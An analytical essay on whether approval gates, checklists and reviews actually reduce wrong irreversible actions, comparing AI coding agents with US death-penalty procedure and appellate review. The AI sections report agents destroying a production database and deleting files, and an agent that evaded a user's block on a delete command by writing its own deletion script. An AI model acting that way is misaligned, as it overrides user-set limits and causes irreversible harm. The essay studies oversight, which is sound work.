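# Do procedural safeguards on irreversible AI actions constrain outcomes or only legitimize them?

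## What it means for a safeguard to constrain an irreversible action

A procedural safeguard is a required step before or after a decision, such as a checklist, an approval or a review. Courts and hospitals have long relied on such steps where mistakes can't be undone. Companies now use them for AI agents, programs in which a language model runs commands, changes files or sends money with little supervision. People add these steps to reduce wrong actions, but the steps may do little more than increase confidence in the actions, and an outsider will find it hard to tell which has happened.

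In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev, who runs free online courses for data engineers, describes losing his course database on the night of 26 February 2026 while moving a website with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent was using Terraform, which creates and deletes cloud infrastructure according to a "state file" that lists everything it manages. Grigorev had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform began to build duplicates of a system that already existed. He stopped it, told the agent to delete the duplicates, and copied the old file across. The agent unpacked the file into its working folder without Grigorev noticing, and then proposed to finish the cleanup with a single command, "terraform destroy". Terraform was now using the old file, which listed the live system, so the command deleted the database, including two and a half years of homework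 and projects, and the automatic backups.

Before that command deletes anything, Terraform lists what it will delete, warns that "There is no undo", and waits for someone to type "yes", according to *Destroy infrastructure*, a tutorial from Terraform's maker, HashiCorp. Grigorev's timeline records an auto-approve command, which skips this confirmation, and he says in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that he had also switched off Claude Code's permission prompts. The prompts might not have saved the database, because Grigorev saw the proposal to run the command and agreed to it, thinking only duplicates were at stake. A list that included the live database might have corrected him if he had read it.

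### Degrees of irreversibility

Amazon Web Services, which hosted the database, had a copy of the backup that customers cannot see, and restored the database from it after 24 hours. Grigorev had not known the copy existed and could not have accessed it himself.

An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its harm or compensate for it afterwards with acceptable effort and expense. The definition includes compensation because nobody can return lost years to a wrongly imprisoned person. If reversal meant restoring the exact earlier state, prison would be as irreversible as execution. *The Impermissibility of Execution* (Yost, 2023) uses Michael Davis's distinction between absolute revocation, which puts the person back where they were, and substantial revocation, which compensates them on a scale that fits the wrong. Prison is revocable in the second sense.

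Execution seems different because a dead person cannot receive compensation, but Yost considers a counterexample in which a dying father lives only to pay for his daughter's education. The state wrongly executes him, then clears his name and pays a million dollars into his estate, which advances his main goal further than he could have done alive. Yost replies that compensation is only part of a remedy. The state must also restore the person's ability to direct his life by his own aims, and a payment to an heir cannot do that.

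Yost goes on to argue for abolition, reasoning that sentencers can never tell which of their confident judgments are mistaken. The point about timing doesn't depend on that conclusion. Later correction offsets some of the risk of error, but when it is impossible, only what happens before the act can reduce that risk.

Writers on AI agents have arrived at a similar definition. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can revise work in progress, counts an action as irreversible when no compensation exists or its cost is prohibitive. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, divide agent actions into five classes:

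| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing has changed | Reading a database |
| R1, restorable | The person in charge can write a saved earlier state back, and no outsider has seen the change | Editing a private file with a saved copy |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost | Creating a database table |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Changing access rights |
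| R4, irreversible | Nothing recalls or compensates for it | Sending a confidential file to outsiders |

The same kind of action can be more or less reversible. In November 2026 Claude deleted a year of a law professor's lecture notes while renumbering pages, but this was only a nuisance because the professor recovered them through Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. A month earlier, an agent reportedly wiped the finished edit of a Swedish television season. Months of work were lost because the backup system had failed, and the producers had to recut the season from raw footage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. The broadcaster blamed "the human factor" and not AI. A death is less reversible than either deletion,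 since nothing can restore the life.

Transfers of money and leaks of information are harder to undo than changes to files. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) classes moving funds as irreversible and drafting a memo as fully reversible. A backup doesn't undo a leak, because people still know what they have read. Even a successful undo can do damage. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file that a second person had since edited, the second person's edits were lost in every test.

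Sorting actions this way takes judgment. Waghmare and Sufi classed 115 of 536 agent tools as irreversible, but when Sufi rated 148 of the tools with AI help, only 75 ratings matched the draft labels and 67 were more severe. Their scale also leaves out how bad the harm is. A payment that the bank can claw back may do more harm than the permanent loss of a scratch file.

### Steps and limits

A checklist lists items for someone to confirm before going ahead. It prompts memory and attention, but a team can tick every box without looking. An approval gate holds the action until a person or an automated checker allows it. A review examines a decision already made. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes gates, reviews and a hybrid of the two as common patterns in deployed agents. In the hybrid, the agent works alone until a risk signal, such as an irreversible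 operation, halts it for a human.

The timing of a safeguard matters a great deal when an action is irreversible. Reviewing a deletion afterward cannot bring back the data. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) notes that a checkpoint placed after a payment or a sent message records consent too late. The paper reviewed 63 public papers and documents on AI agents and found monitoring records clearly described in 37, the placement of checkpoints in 6 and recovery in 2, though developers may have controls that they do not publish. Courts have more time to review a death sentence, because years pass before the execution and an appeal can be heard in between.

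A substantive limit rules out an outcome instead of adding a step before it. An agent without credentials for the live database cannot delete it, even if its user isn't paying attention. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) combines limits with approval gates. Fixed rules block dangerous actions and approve harmless ones, so a person reviews only the rest. This is meant to avoid approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention after approving many mostly harmless requests. The framework also includes containment, such as isolated workspaces and spending caps, to limit the damage when a wrong action gets past the gate.

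Some limits are weaker than they look. Grigorev told Rootly about a Twitter post describing a user who had blocked the standard delete command. When OpenAI's agent Codex hit the block, it wrote a short program that deleted the files. The user had blocked only one way of deleting them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated checker designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to outside destinations. This constrains the agent, but the user can still leave the mode or run the command by hand.

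After the deletion, Grigorev began reading every plan and running every destructive command himself, which is a gate. He also switched on deletion protection, though he admits someone could switch it off, and he keeps backups that Terraform does not manage. The backups don't prevent a wrong action, but they make the next deletion reversible.

### Two hypotheses and a break-even point

One hypothesis is that procedural safeguards constrain actions, meaning that they change what people and machines do so that fewer wrong actions happen. The other is that they legitimize a practice, meaning that they lead people to believe it is justified, whether or not its outcomes have improved. Shi and DiFranzo argue that visible records of what an agent did can legitimize handing work to it, while the burden of proving an error falls on the people least able to inspect the process. They did not measure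 this effect, since they studied documents and no users. The legal scholars Carol and Jordan Steiker had already made a similar case about capital punishment.

Both hypotheses can be true of the same safeguard. It may stop some errors while the confidence it creates leads people to attempt more irreversible actions, or to take less care beforehand. It has a net benefit only if the errors it stops outweigh the ones this confidence causes.

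Take N actions, a share p of them wrong, and a safeguard that stops a share c of the wrong ones, its catch rate. The number of wrong actions that get through is

N × p × (1 − c).

Now let people respond to the safeguard. They attempt more actions, by a factor of 1 + g, and they prepare each one less carefully because somebody will check it, which raises the share of wrong actions by a factor of 1 + d. Dividing the new number of errors by the old N × p gives the condition under which the safeguard still helps:

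(1 + g)(1 + d)(1 − c) < 1.

| Situation | Actions | Share wrong | Catch rate | Wrong actions carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 1,000 | 5% | 0 | 50 |
| Safeguard, same behaviour | 1,000 | 5% | 20% | 40 |
| 25% more actions | 1,250 | 5% | 20% | 50 |
| 25% more actions and 10% less care | 1,250 | 5.5% | 20% | 55 |

The weaker a safeguard is, the less volume has to grow to cancel its benefit. At a catch rate of 20%, a 25% increase is enough; at 50%, volume would have to double, and at 90%, it would have to grow tenfold. A 25% increase is plausible. Anthropic reports that business users of its automated checker submit about 25% more code changes. However, keen users may have been submitting more to begin with, most code changes are easy to reverse, and the checker catches much more than 20% in the company's tests.

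The error rate in the third row falls from 5% to about 4%, which is a fair defence of the extra 250 actions if people can repair the errors. The total number of errors matters more when they are irreversible, because the people who benefit from the additional actions are rarely the ones who bear the additional loss. The formula also treats all errors as equally bad and leaves out the harm done by blocking sound actions, so it is only a starting point for assessing a safeguard.

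The catch rate depends on how often wrong actions reach the gate and how often the reviewer recognises them. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs and found that their gate would have paused the attack-related action in all 29 runs where they could identify one. A simpler rule, based on whether an action reads or writes data, would have paused it in 18. These results measure only how often the actions reach the gate. If the reviewer rejects one wrong action in five, a gate that pauses every wrong action still has a catch rate of 20%.

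Estimates of c can also go wrong when the agent and the reviewer find the same cases hard. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on AI models that write, defend and test software, shows that the chance of an error escaping equals the average error rate times the reviewer's average miss rate, plus the covariance of the two. The covariance is positive when the same cases are hard for both. Suppose that half of 1,000 cases are easy, and that in these the agent errs 1% of the time and the reviewer misses 20% of the errors. In the hard half, the figures are 9% and 80%. Multiplying the average error rate of 5% by the average miss rate of 50% gives an estimate of 25 escaped errors, but 37 escape, one from the easy half and 36 from the hard half. The reviewer therefore catches 26% of the agent's errors, rather than the 50% implied by the average miss rate.

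Ghanem expects the overlap to be worse when one family of models both does the work and checks it, but labels this a hypothesis for all three roles. The problem also applies to people. Ghanem cites an older experiment in which 27 independently written programs tended to fail on the same inputs, and adds that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it. This can lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when available evidence contradicts it.

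### Why approval rates mislead

The share of requests that reviewers approve is the easiest figure to collect about a gate, but it is nearly useless for estimating the catch rate, the share of bad requests they reject. If 30 of 1,000 requests are bad, a perfect reviewer rejects those 30 and approves 97%. A reviewer who rejects 3% at random also approves 97%, but on average stops only about one bad request and rejects about 29 good ones. A lower approval rate isn't reliable evidence of careful review either, since a reviewer who rejects 30% at random stops on average only nine of the bad requests and rejects 291 good ones.

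Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic infers that many of them click through by reflex. It concedes that most prompts probably concern safe commands, so careful users would also approve most of them. It adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they can be choosy, but people may reject a plan over taste. Anthropic's inference may well be right, but the evidence for it comes from a different experiment.

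### How to test a safeguard

In that experiment, Anthropic planted known errors. A research vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. Of 1,053 paid testers, 13.6% caught it. Planting errors gives a direct estimate of the catch rate if the planted errors resemble real ones and the reviewers behave as they would at work. These testers were working on someone else's project and had nothing of their own to lose. To check the resemblance, Ghanem proposes dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the agent's own errors by the miss rate on independently planted errors. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. In the example with easy and hard cases, the ratio would be about 1.5.

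Researchers cannot tell from planted errors whether people attempt more or prepare less because the safeguard exists. To find out, they have to compare outcomes with and without the safeguard, ideally assigning it at random. Otherwise, the more careful organisations may be the ones that adopt it, making it look more effective than it is. The great advantage of this comparison is that it measures the combined effect of c, g and d. But the worst irreversible errors are rare, so a study may need a very large number of actions to detect a difference.

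Measuring the review itself is easier. If a reviewer approves in two seconds something that takes two minutes to read, they did not examine it. A long pause is much weaker evidence that they did. An auditor can measure reviewers' independence by having them record their own judgment before they see the machine's recommendation, then counting how often they change it. A reviewer's general conscientiousness is a poor substitute for these measurements. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who use coding agents, found that among those who carefully review most or all of the generated code, 61% often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers who worried about the risks did not consistently approve actions with more care.

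### The death penalty as a comparison

The United States has regulated the death penalty by procedure since 1976, when the Supreme Court upheld new sentencing statutes and executions could resume. An execution is irreversible, and few decisions go through as many steps: a separate sentencing hearing, a direct appeal, and further rounds of court review that can last for decades. Researchers have had fifty years to study the results. Because the rules differ between states and changed on known dates, researchers can make comparisons that are not yet possible for AI agents, which have a short history.

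Lawyers spend years on a capital case, while a permission prompt gets seconds of attention. A procedure that fails in court has therefore failed despite having time for review that software gates rarely allow, and one that succeeds there may have worked because of that time. The true share of wrong death sentences is also unknown, because researchers can't test a capital trial with a defendant they know is innocent and have had to rely on the errors that were discovered.

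## Sentencing rules after 1976 and arbitrary death sentences

A death sentence can be wrong even if the defendant is guilty. It is arbitrary if most people who commit similar murders go to prison and no one can identify a reason for the difference. Researchers can look for this kind of error without knowing who is innocent, by comparing sentences in similar cases. The sentencing rules that the Supreme Court approved in 1976 were meant to reduce such errors.

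### Juries without rules

Until 1972 most states let juries choose between death and prison without legal guidance. Jurors rarely heard about the defendant's background or criminal record, according to Weisberg's encyclopedia entry *Capital Punishment*.

California did hold a separate hearing on the penalty, but its juries were just as free to choose the sentence. In 1967 Dennis McGautha and a partner named Wilkinson robbed two stores, and one of them shot and killed a storekeeper's husband. The trial evidence didn't settle which of them had fired. At the penalty hearing each man blamed the other, and the judge told the jurors that they were "entirely free to act according to your own judgment, conscience, and absolute discretion". The jurors chose life imprisonment for Wilkinson and death for McGautha. They may have had good reasons, since McGautha had four earlier felony convictions, including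 one for murder, but they didn't have to state them.

In *McGautha v. California* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected McGautha's argument that a state could not let juries impose death sentences without standards to guide them. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that lawmakers had tried for centuries to define in advance which killers should die, and had always failed. In 1794, for example, Pennsylvania limited the death penalty to "wilful, deliberate, and premeditated" murders and a few others, but within a year the distinction had practically disappeared. Juries sometimes refused to convict defendants who plainly fitted such definitions because they did not want them hanged. Legislatures eventually stopped trying to control these decisions and formally gave juries discretion. Harlan concluded that writing usable criteria was "beyond present human ability".

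Harlan considered a list of eight aggravating and eight mitigating circumstances that the American Law Institute, which drafts model laws, had proposed for juries to weigh. He thought it would exert only "the most minimal control". The list was incomplete, it did not assign weights to the items, and it could not stop a jury that was determined to decide on a whim. He predicted that any general standard would be either meaningless or too obvious for a jury to need.

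### From Furman to Gregg

The Court changed course a year later in Furman v. Georgia (1972), when five of the nine justices voted to overturn the death sentences before them, each for his own reasons. Justice Potter Stewart compared the sentences to being struck by lightning, because many other people had committed equally terrible crimes and gone to prison. Justice Byron White saw "no meaningful basis" for distinguishing the few who were sentenced to death from the many who were not. Both had joined Harlan's opinion the year before. The decision invalidated virtually every death penalty system in the country (Denno, 2016, *Courting Abolition*), but 35 states had passed new statutes by 1976.

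Some of these statutes made the death penalty mandatory for certain murders. Others, called guided-discretion statutes, let a jury choose death only after it had found a listed aggravating factor and considered any mitigating evidence. Seven justices of the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Georgia's guided-discretion statute in *Gregg v. Georgia* (1976).

In November 1973 Fred Simmons and Bob Moore picked up two hitchhikers, Troy Gregg and Floyd Allen. The next morning Simmons and Moore were found dead in a ditch in Georgia. Police arrested Gregg in Simmons's car with the murder weapon in his pocket. He admitted to the shootings but said he had acted in self-defence.

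1. **The guilt trial.** The jury heard only about the crime, and convicted Gregg of two murders and two armed robberies. Holding this trial first keeps a defendant's past, which matters to the sentence, from influencing the verdict.

2. **The penalty hearing.** The same jury then considered the sentence. Either side could have offered more evidence, but neither did, and the lawyers simply argued about whether Gregg should die.

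3. **The aggravating factors.** The judge said that the jury could not consider death unless it found at least one of three factors beyond a reasonable doubt: that Gregg had killed during another capital crime, that he had killed for money and a car, or that the murders were "outrageously and wantonly vile". The jury found the first two.

4. **The choice.** Finding a factor did not oblige the jury to choose death. It could take into account anything in Gregg's favour, and could have spared him without finding any mitigating circumstance at all. It chose death on all four counts.

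5. **The automatic appeal.** The trial judge filled in a questionnaire of six and a half pages, which asked about the quality of the defence, the role of race and any remaining doubt about guilt. Georgia's supreme court then had to decide whether passion or prejudice had influenced the sentence, whether the evidence supported the aggravating factor, and whether the sentence was out of line with those in similar cases. It upheld the death sentences for murder. It threw out those for robbery, partly because Georgia juries rarely imposed death for that crime.

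Gregg's own case shows one weakness of the rules. The jury found two aggravating factors, but both came from the same robbery, so the second added little information about how bad the murders were.

Gregg's lawyers called the changes cosmetic because prosecutors could still choose whom to charge with a capital crime, juries could still convict of a lesser crime, and the state could still grant clemency. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that these decisions only remove people from consideration for the death penalty, whereas Furman was about the decision to impose it. This reply is weak because if officials spare nine of ten similar murderers for no good reason, they have singled out the tenth as arbitrarily as if they had picked him directly. The Court argued more convincingly that, to close off every route to mercy, a state would have to forbid plea bargains and clemency and overturn acquittals,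 which no American court would accept.

### How many murders the factors covered

The reform could reduce arbitrariness by narrowing who could be sentenced to death. Baldus, Pulaski and Woodworth (1983), in *Comparative Review of Death Sentences*, tested this with 594 defendants whom Georgia juries convicted of murder under the new statute, mostly between 1973 and 1978. About 78% of the cases had at least one aggravating factor. The researchers coded the "vile" factor as present in 288 cases, nearly half the total.

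| Aggravating factors present | Cases | Prosecutor sought death | Sentenced to death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 132 | 6% | 0% |
| 1 | 150 | 11% | 3% |
| 2 | 136 | 35% | 12% |
| 3 | 99 | 63% | 37% |
| 4 | 62 | 73% | 53% |
| 5 or 6 | 15 | 73% | 60% |

The requirement of at least one factor is a substantive limit, since it rules out death for defendants with none. None of the 132 defendants in the first row received a death sentence. However, the limit probably saved few lives, because juries and prosecutors were already lenient in the mildest cases. If these defendants had faced the same 3% rate as those with one factor, about four would have been sentenced to death, compared with the 100 whom Georgia juries did sentence to death.

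The rest of the table is more favorable to the reform. Death sentences were concentrated in the worst cases, and 79 of the 100 went to defendants with three or more factors, so the sentences don't look random. But prosecutors and juries may have reserved death sentences for the worst cases before 1972 too, so the pattern alone doesn't show that the new rules produced it.

Even among defendants with at least one aggravating factor, only 22% received a death sentence. Justice White had expected juries to choose death in a substantial portion of such cases once the law narrowed which ones were eligible. Much of the gap came from prosecutors, who sought death in about 40% of eligible cases. Juries agreed in 55% of those (0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22). The statute gave detailed instructions to the jury but none to the prosecutor, who made the first and more selective decision.

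### Race and the middle of the range

A low rate of death sentences would matter less if prosecutors and juries had defensible reasons for choosing whom to sentence to death. But in the same 594 cases, Baldus and colleagues found that 24% of defendants with white victims were sentenced to death, compared with 6% of those with black victims. A gap of about nine percentage points remained after they controlled for more than 150 features of the crime and the defendant.

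This research reached the Supreme Court through Warren McCleskey, a black man sentenced to death for killing a white police officer during a robbery. His lawyers relied on a larger pair of studies by the same researchers, covering more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases from the 1970s. The U.S. Supreme Court's *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987) sets out the main results, before any adjustment for the seriousness of the crime:

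| Defendant and victim | Prosecutor sought death | Sentenced to death |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendant, white victim | 70% | 22% |
| White defendant, white victim | 32% | 8% |
| White defendant, black victim | 19% | 3% |
| Black defendant, black victim | 15% | 1% |

Overall, 4% of black defendants were sentenced to death, compared with 7% of white defendants. This is compatible with the table because most black defendants had black victims. The 4% rate implies that only about one in seven of their cases involved a white victim. Anyone who looked only at the defendant's race would have concluded that Georgia favoured black defendants.

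In one of the models, which adjusted for 39 nonracial factors, the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white and 1.1 times as high when the defendant was black. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The Court described defendants with white victims as 4.3 times "as likely" to receive death, but a ratio of odds can be much larger than a ratio of likelihoods. The disparity is large on either measure. In cases of middling seriousness, 34.4% of defendants with white victims received death, against 14.4% of those with black victims. The first group was therefore 2.4 times as likely to be sentenced to death, and its odds were 3.1 times as high.

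David Baldus, who led the research, testified that the effect of race disappeared in the most extreme murders, where almost everyone would agree on the sentence. It appeared in cases of middling severity, such as McCleskey's, where prosecutors and juries had a real choice. If Baldus was right, the rules worked best in cases where most people would have agreed on the sentence without them.

The figure of 1.1 is evidence in the reform's favour. The defendant's race had a stronger effect in Georgia before Furman, so one form of discrimination seems to have shrunk. The new rules may be part of the reason, but attitudes to race and the make-up of juries were changing in the same years, and comparing one state before and after a reform cannot separate these causes.

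The trial judge who first heard McCleskey's claim also doubted the data. The researchers had incomplete records, so in many cases they could not tell whether a penalty hearing had taken place, and in some they did not know whether the prosecutor had offered a plea bargain or how credible the witnesses were. A prosecutor might reasonably stop seeking a death sentence because of a poor witness, and if such problems were more common in cases with black victims, they would explain part of the gap. They are less likely to explain all of it, because the gap was large and the researchers accounted for many other factors.

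The Supreme Court assumed that the study was sound and still ruled against McCleskey, by five votes to four. It held that to show unequal treatment, he had to prove that someone in his own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose, and statistics about other cases could not prove that. The Court also presumed that his sentence was not arbitrary, because he had been sentenced under procedures that focus a jury's discretion on the crime and the defendant. The majority also worried that accepting his claim would open every other criminal penalty to the same challenge.

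In 1976 the justices approved Georgia's procedures because they expected them to make sentencing less arbitrary. In 1987 McCleskey offered evidence about how sentencing had turned out, and the majority cited the procedures as a reason to discount it. If a court treats the existence of a safeguard as proof that it works, no measurement of outcomes can persuade the court that the safeguard fails to constrain them.

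### Comparing each sentence with similar cases

The Georgia procedure ended with comparative proportionality review, a comparison with similar cases that was meant to catch whatever the earlier steps had missed. In Gregg, Stewart predicted that this review would substantially eliminate the possibility that an "aberrant jury" could sentence someone to death.

On review, Georgia's court did throw out Gregg's death sentences for armed robbery and every other death sentence for that crime that came before it in those years. It also reduced a death sentence for rape to life. These cases involved whole categories of crime for which juries hardly ever chose death. In 1977 the Supreme Court ruled out death for the rape of an adult woman, which replaced case-by-case review of those sentences with a substantive limit.

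Murder sentences were harder to compare, because judges first have to decide which murders are alike. Georgia's court said in a case called Moore that it would not affirm a death sentence unless juries had "generally" imposed death in similar cases. It affirmed Moore's sentence on the ground that juries in similar cases had imposed death, but Baldus and colleagues found that only 39% of the cases it listed as similar had ended in a death sentence.

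The researchers then repeated the comparison for 68 death sentences that the Georgia court had affirmed. They called a sentence presumptively excessive if fewer than 35% of similar cases had ended in a death sentence, and presumptively evenhanded if at least 80% had. They tried several ways of finding similar cases. One matched cases on a few conspicuous facts, as the court claimed to do. Another used a statistical index of the features that best predicted a death sentence.

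| Method of finding similar cases | Average death rate in similar cases | Presumptively excessive | Presumptively evenhanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous facts | 46% | 25% | 10% |
| Statistical index | 68% | 13% | 50% |

The index makes Georgia look much more consistent, partly because the researchers built it from the sentences that juries had actually imposed. They also acknowledged that its cut-offs are conventions. Another researcher, Barnett, sorted the Georgia cases by a more intuitive method and reached similar results. Baldus, Woodworth and Pulaski (1985), in *Monitoring and Evaluating Contemporary Death Sentencing Systems*, report that both studies found over half of the death sentences not to be excessive. A substantial minority still look like the kind of error that the review was supposed to stop.

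The review's catch rate can't be calculated from these figures, because all 68 sentences had already passed the review and any it caught are missing. Still, under either method, at least nine sentences passed even though the death-sentencing rate among similar cases was low.

By 1983, more than twenty states had laws requiring some form of this review. That year the Supreme Court reinstated a Georgia death sentence, partly because it had been assured that the state's court would set aside excessive ones. But in Pulley v. Harris, decided in January 1984, the Court held that California didn't need the review because the state's system had enough other safeguards. States could therefore drop or neglect the only step that compared outcomes across cases and still satisfy the Constitution.

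### Consistency and mercy

Some of this inconsistency was by design. On the same day as Gregg, the Court struck down the mandatory statutes of North Carolina and Louisiana because a sentencer must be able to consider the individual defendant. By the time of McCleskey, the Court required states to set a threshold below which nobody could be sentenced to death, and above that threshold it barred them from stopping a jury from considering any relevant reason for mercy.

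The post-1976 rules aim for both consistent sentences and individual treatment of defendants, and these aims conflict. Two juries can hear the same evidence of a terrible childhood and reach different conclusions, and the law protects their freedom to do so. A mandatory rule would remove that difference but would also lead to the execution of people whom almost any jury would spare. Defenders of the rules can fairly say that treating defendants as individuals makes some unevenness unavoidable. That defence justifies differences that come from the defendant's life or character, but not those that come from the race of the victim. Because a jury need not explain its decision to show mercy, there is no record of which kind of difference led to it.

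Harlan's prediction has held up fairly well, though not completely. If the criteria helped to concentrate death sentences in the worst cases, they did more than he expected. But they covered most murders and, as he predicted, left the middle cases to the jury. After Furman, many states copied all or part of the list in the American Law Institute's model statute, which Harlan had criticised, so the list shaped the system that the Court went on to regulate. The institute later invited Carol and Jordan Steiker to report on what it should do with the statute, as Denno notes, and withdrew it in 2009.

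### A lottery for executions

A death sentence can be reversed until the state carries it out, and most have not been carried out. Phillips and Marceau report in *Whom the State Kills* that from 1973 to June 2019, American courts sentenced more than 8,000 people to death and states executed about 1,500. Some of the others were still awaiting execution, and many had won their appeals. Arbitrariness in who is executed therefore matters even more than arbitrariness in sentencing.

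Phillips and Marceau followed the cases in Baldus's larger study to their end. Defendants convicted of killing white victims were 17 times more likely to be executed than those convicted of killing black victims, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *35 Years After McCleskey v. Kemp*. The years of review after sentencing had therefore not removed the racial disparity. But the exact multiple depends on a small number of executions. The Center's *Study Finds Staggering Race of Victim Disparities in Georgia Executions* reports that fewer than 1% of the nearly 2,500 cases ended in execution, which is fewer than 25 people. Two or three more executions for killing black victims would have lowered the ratio sharply.

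Differences between states are much easier to see. In a 2014 article that the Death Penalty Information Center (2014) summarises, the Steikers compared Texas and Virginia with California and Pennsylvania. Texas and Virginia had carried out 620 executions, almost half of the national total since the 1970s. California and Pennsylvania had imposed more death sentences but carried out only 16 executions. The Steikers concluded that the country had "largely replaced a lottery for death sentences with a lottery for executions".

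"Lottery" is an imprecise word for this, because a prisoner in Texas or California could predict his chances fairly well. The difference between the two states is still arbitrary in the sense that Stewart and White had in mind, because it has little to do with how bad the murder was. The first half of the Steikers' phrase is also more favorable to the sentencing rules than the Georgia evidence warrants, since the race of the victim still affected who was sentenced to death there.

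The Steikers argue that regulation itself caused the change. Each new rule gives a condemned prisoner another ground for appeal, and states differ widely in how quickly their courts decide those appeals and how often they grant them.

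## Appeals and the errors they found

A condemned prisoner in the United States can go through three rounds of court review before an execution, and for decades judges overturned most death sentences on review. *A Broken System* (Liebman, Fagan and West, 2000) counted 2,370 death sentences overturned between 1973 and 1995. States executed 313 people in the same period.

These figures suggest that review constrained executions a great deal. But they don't measure how many wrong sentences the judges missed, and critics dispute how many of the overturned sentences were wrong.

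### Three rounds of review

| Round | Who decides | What they can consider | What they usually cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct appeal | Normally the state's highest criminal court | Legal mistakes visible in the trial record | New evidence |
| State post-conviction review | Often the original trial judge, then higher state courts | New facts that point to a constitutional violation, such as evidence the police hid | Claims the prisoner could have raised on direct appeal |
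| Federal habeas corpus | A federal trial court, then a federal appeals court | Violations of the federal Constitution that the prisoner has already raised in state court | Mistakes of state law, or doubts about guilt alone |

Suppose a witness comes forward five years after the trial and names a different killer. Judges on direct appeal can't hear her because they work from the trial record. In later proceedings, the prisoner can use her account if the police hid it or if his lawyer failed to look for her, since either may violate the Constitution. If nobody was at fault, he may have no constitutional claim and would then have to rely on his state's rules about new evidence or ask the governor for mercy.

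Judges leave guilt to the jury partly because they read only a transcript, while the jurors watched the witnesses, and because a second trial years later may be less accurate than the first. Federal judges are also wary of overruling states. In Herrera v. Collins (1993), Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that "few rulings would be more disruptive of our federal system" than letting prisoners bring claims of innocence without also claiming a constitutional violation. The Court assumed, but did not decide, that a truly persuasive showing of innocence would make an execution unconstitutional.

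The law professor Hoffmann, in *Substance and Procedure in Capital Cases* (2000), traces the focus on procedure to choices the Supreme Court made soon after 1976. Sandra Lockett was young and had played a small part in a murder that others committed. She argued that the Constitution therefore barred her execution. The Court overturned her sentence in 1978, but only because Ohio had restricted the mitigating evidence she could use. Hoffmann argues that because the Court kept deciding cases this way, a federal judge who thinks the jury convicted the wrong person can do almost nothing about it without finding a procedural mistake.

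### How many sentences judges overturned

American states imposed about 5,760 death sentences from 1973 to 1995. Liebman and his colleagues spent nine years tracing what happened to those sentences, mainly through published court opinions.

| Round | Sentences reviewed | Overturned | Share overturned | Out of every 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct appeal | 4,578 | 1,885 | 41% | 41 |
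| State post-conviction review | No full record | At least 248 | At least 10% | 6 |
| Federal habeas corpus | 599 | 237 | 40% | 21 |

Multiplying the shares of sentences that passed each round (0.59 × 0.90 × 0.60) gives about 0.32. By this calculation, about 32 of every 100 sentences pass all three rounds and judges overturn the other 68. The researchers put the overturn rate for other criminal cases below 15%.

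They counted only serious errors, meaning those that substantially undermine the reliability of the guilty verdict or the death sentence. They relied on the courts to judge this, since judges normally uphold a sentence if they consider a mistake harmless. In the state post-conviction cases, 37% of reversals were due to defence lawyers who performed extremely badly and 16% to prosecutors who had suppressed evidence. To win on either ground, a prisoner must show a reasonable probability that the trial would have ended differently without the error.

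Retrials usually ended differently from the original trials. The researchers knew the outcome of 301 post-conviction reversals. In 247 of them (82%), the prisoner received a lesser sentence or none, and 22 of these prisoners were found not guilty of the capital crime. In the other 54 cases, the prisoner went back to death row.

A retrial can end differently even if nothing went wrong the first time, because witnesses may have died, prosecutors may accept a plea, or the new jury may be more lenient. In the Georgia research, only 46% to 68% of the cases similar to a condemned prisoner's had ended in a death sentence. If retrials ended in death sentences at the same rate, roughly 32% to 54% of prisoners would avoid one with no error to correct. The actual figure was 82%, so the errors probably changed many outcomes, though not all.

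### What a high reversal rate implies

Defenders of the system can read these figures as proof that judges examined death sentences closely and removed the bad ones. Liebman and his colleagues concluded that trials failed so often that judges must have missed some failures. The reversal rate is consistent with both readings, because it is roughly the share of sentences that are wrong multiplied by the share of those that judges catch. A 40% reversal rate could mean that 40% of sentences were wrong and judges caught them all, or that 80% were wrong and judges caught half.

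Courts overturned Virginia's death sentences at less than a quarter of the national rate, and the state carried out a much larger share of its death sentences than any other. Its trials may have been unusually sound, or the judges who reviewed them may have been unusually tolerant of error. At least one case points to tolerance. Earl Washington's death sentence passed a full set of reviews, and he later turned out to be innocent.

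Federal reversals after state review are the best evidence of missed errors. State courts overturned 47 of every 100 sentences and federal judges overturned another 21, so the state courts caught at most 47 of 68 serious errors, or 69%. Liebman, Fagan and West (2000) argue in *Death Matters* that the federal judges were unlikely to be perfect either. However, some federal reversals may have applied rules that the Supreme Court announced after the state courts had ruled, and it would be unfair to count those as errors the state judges missed.

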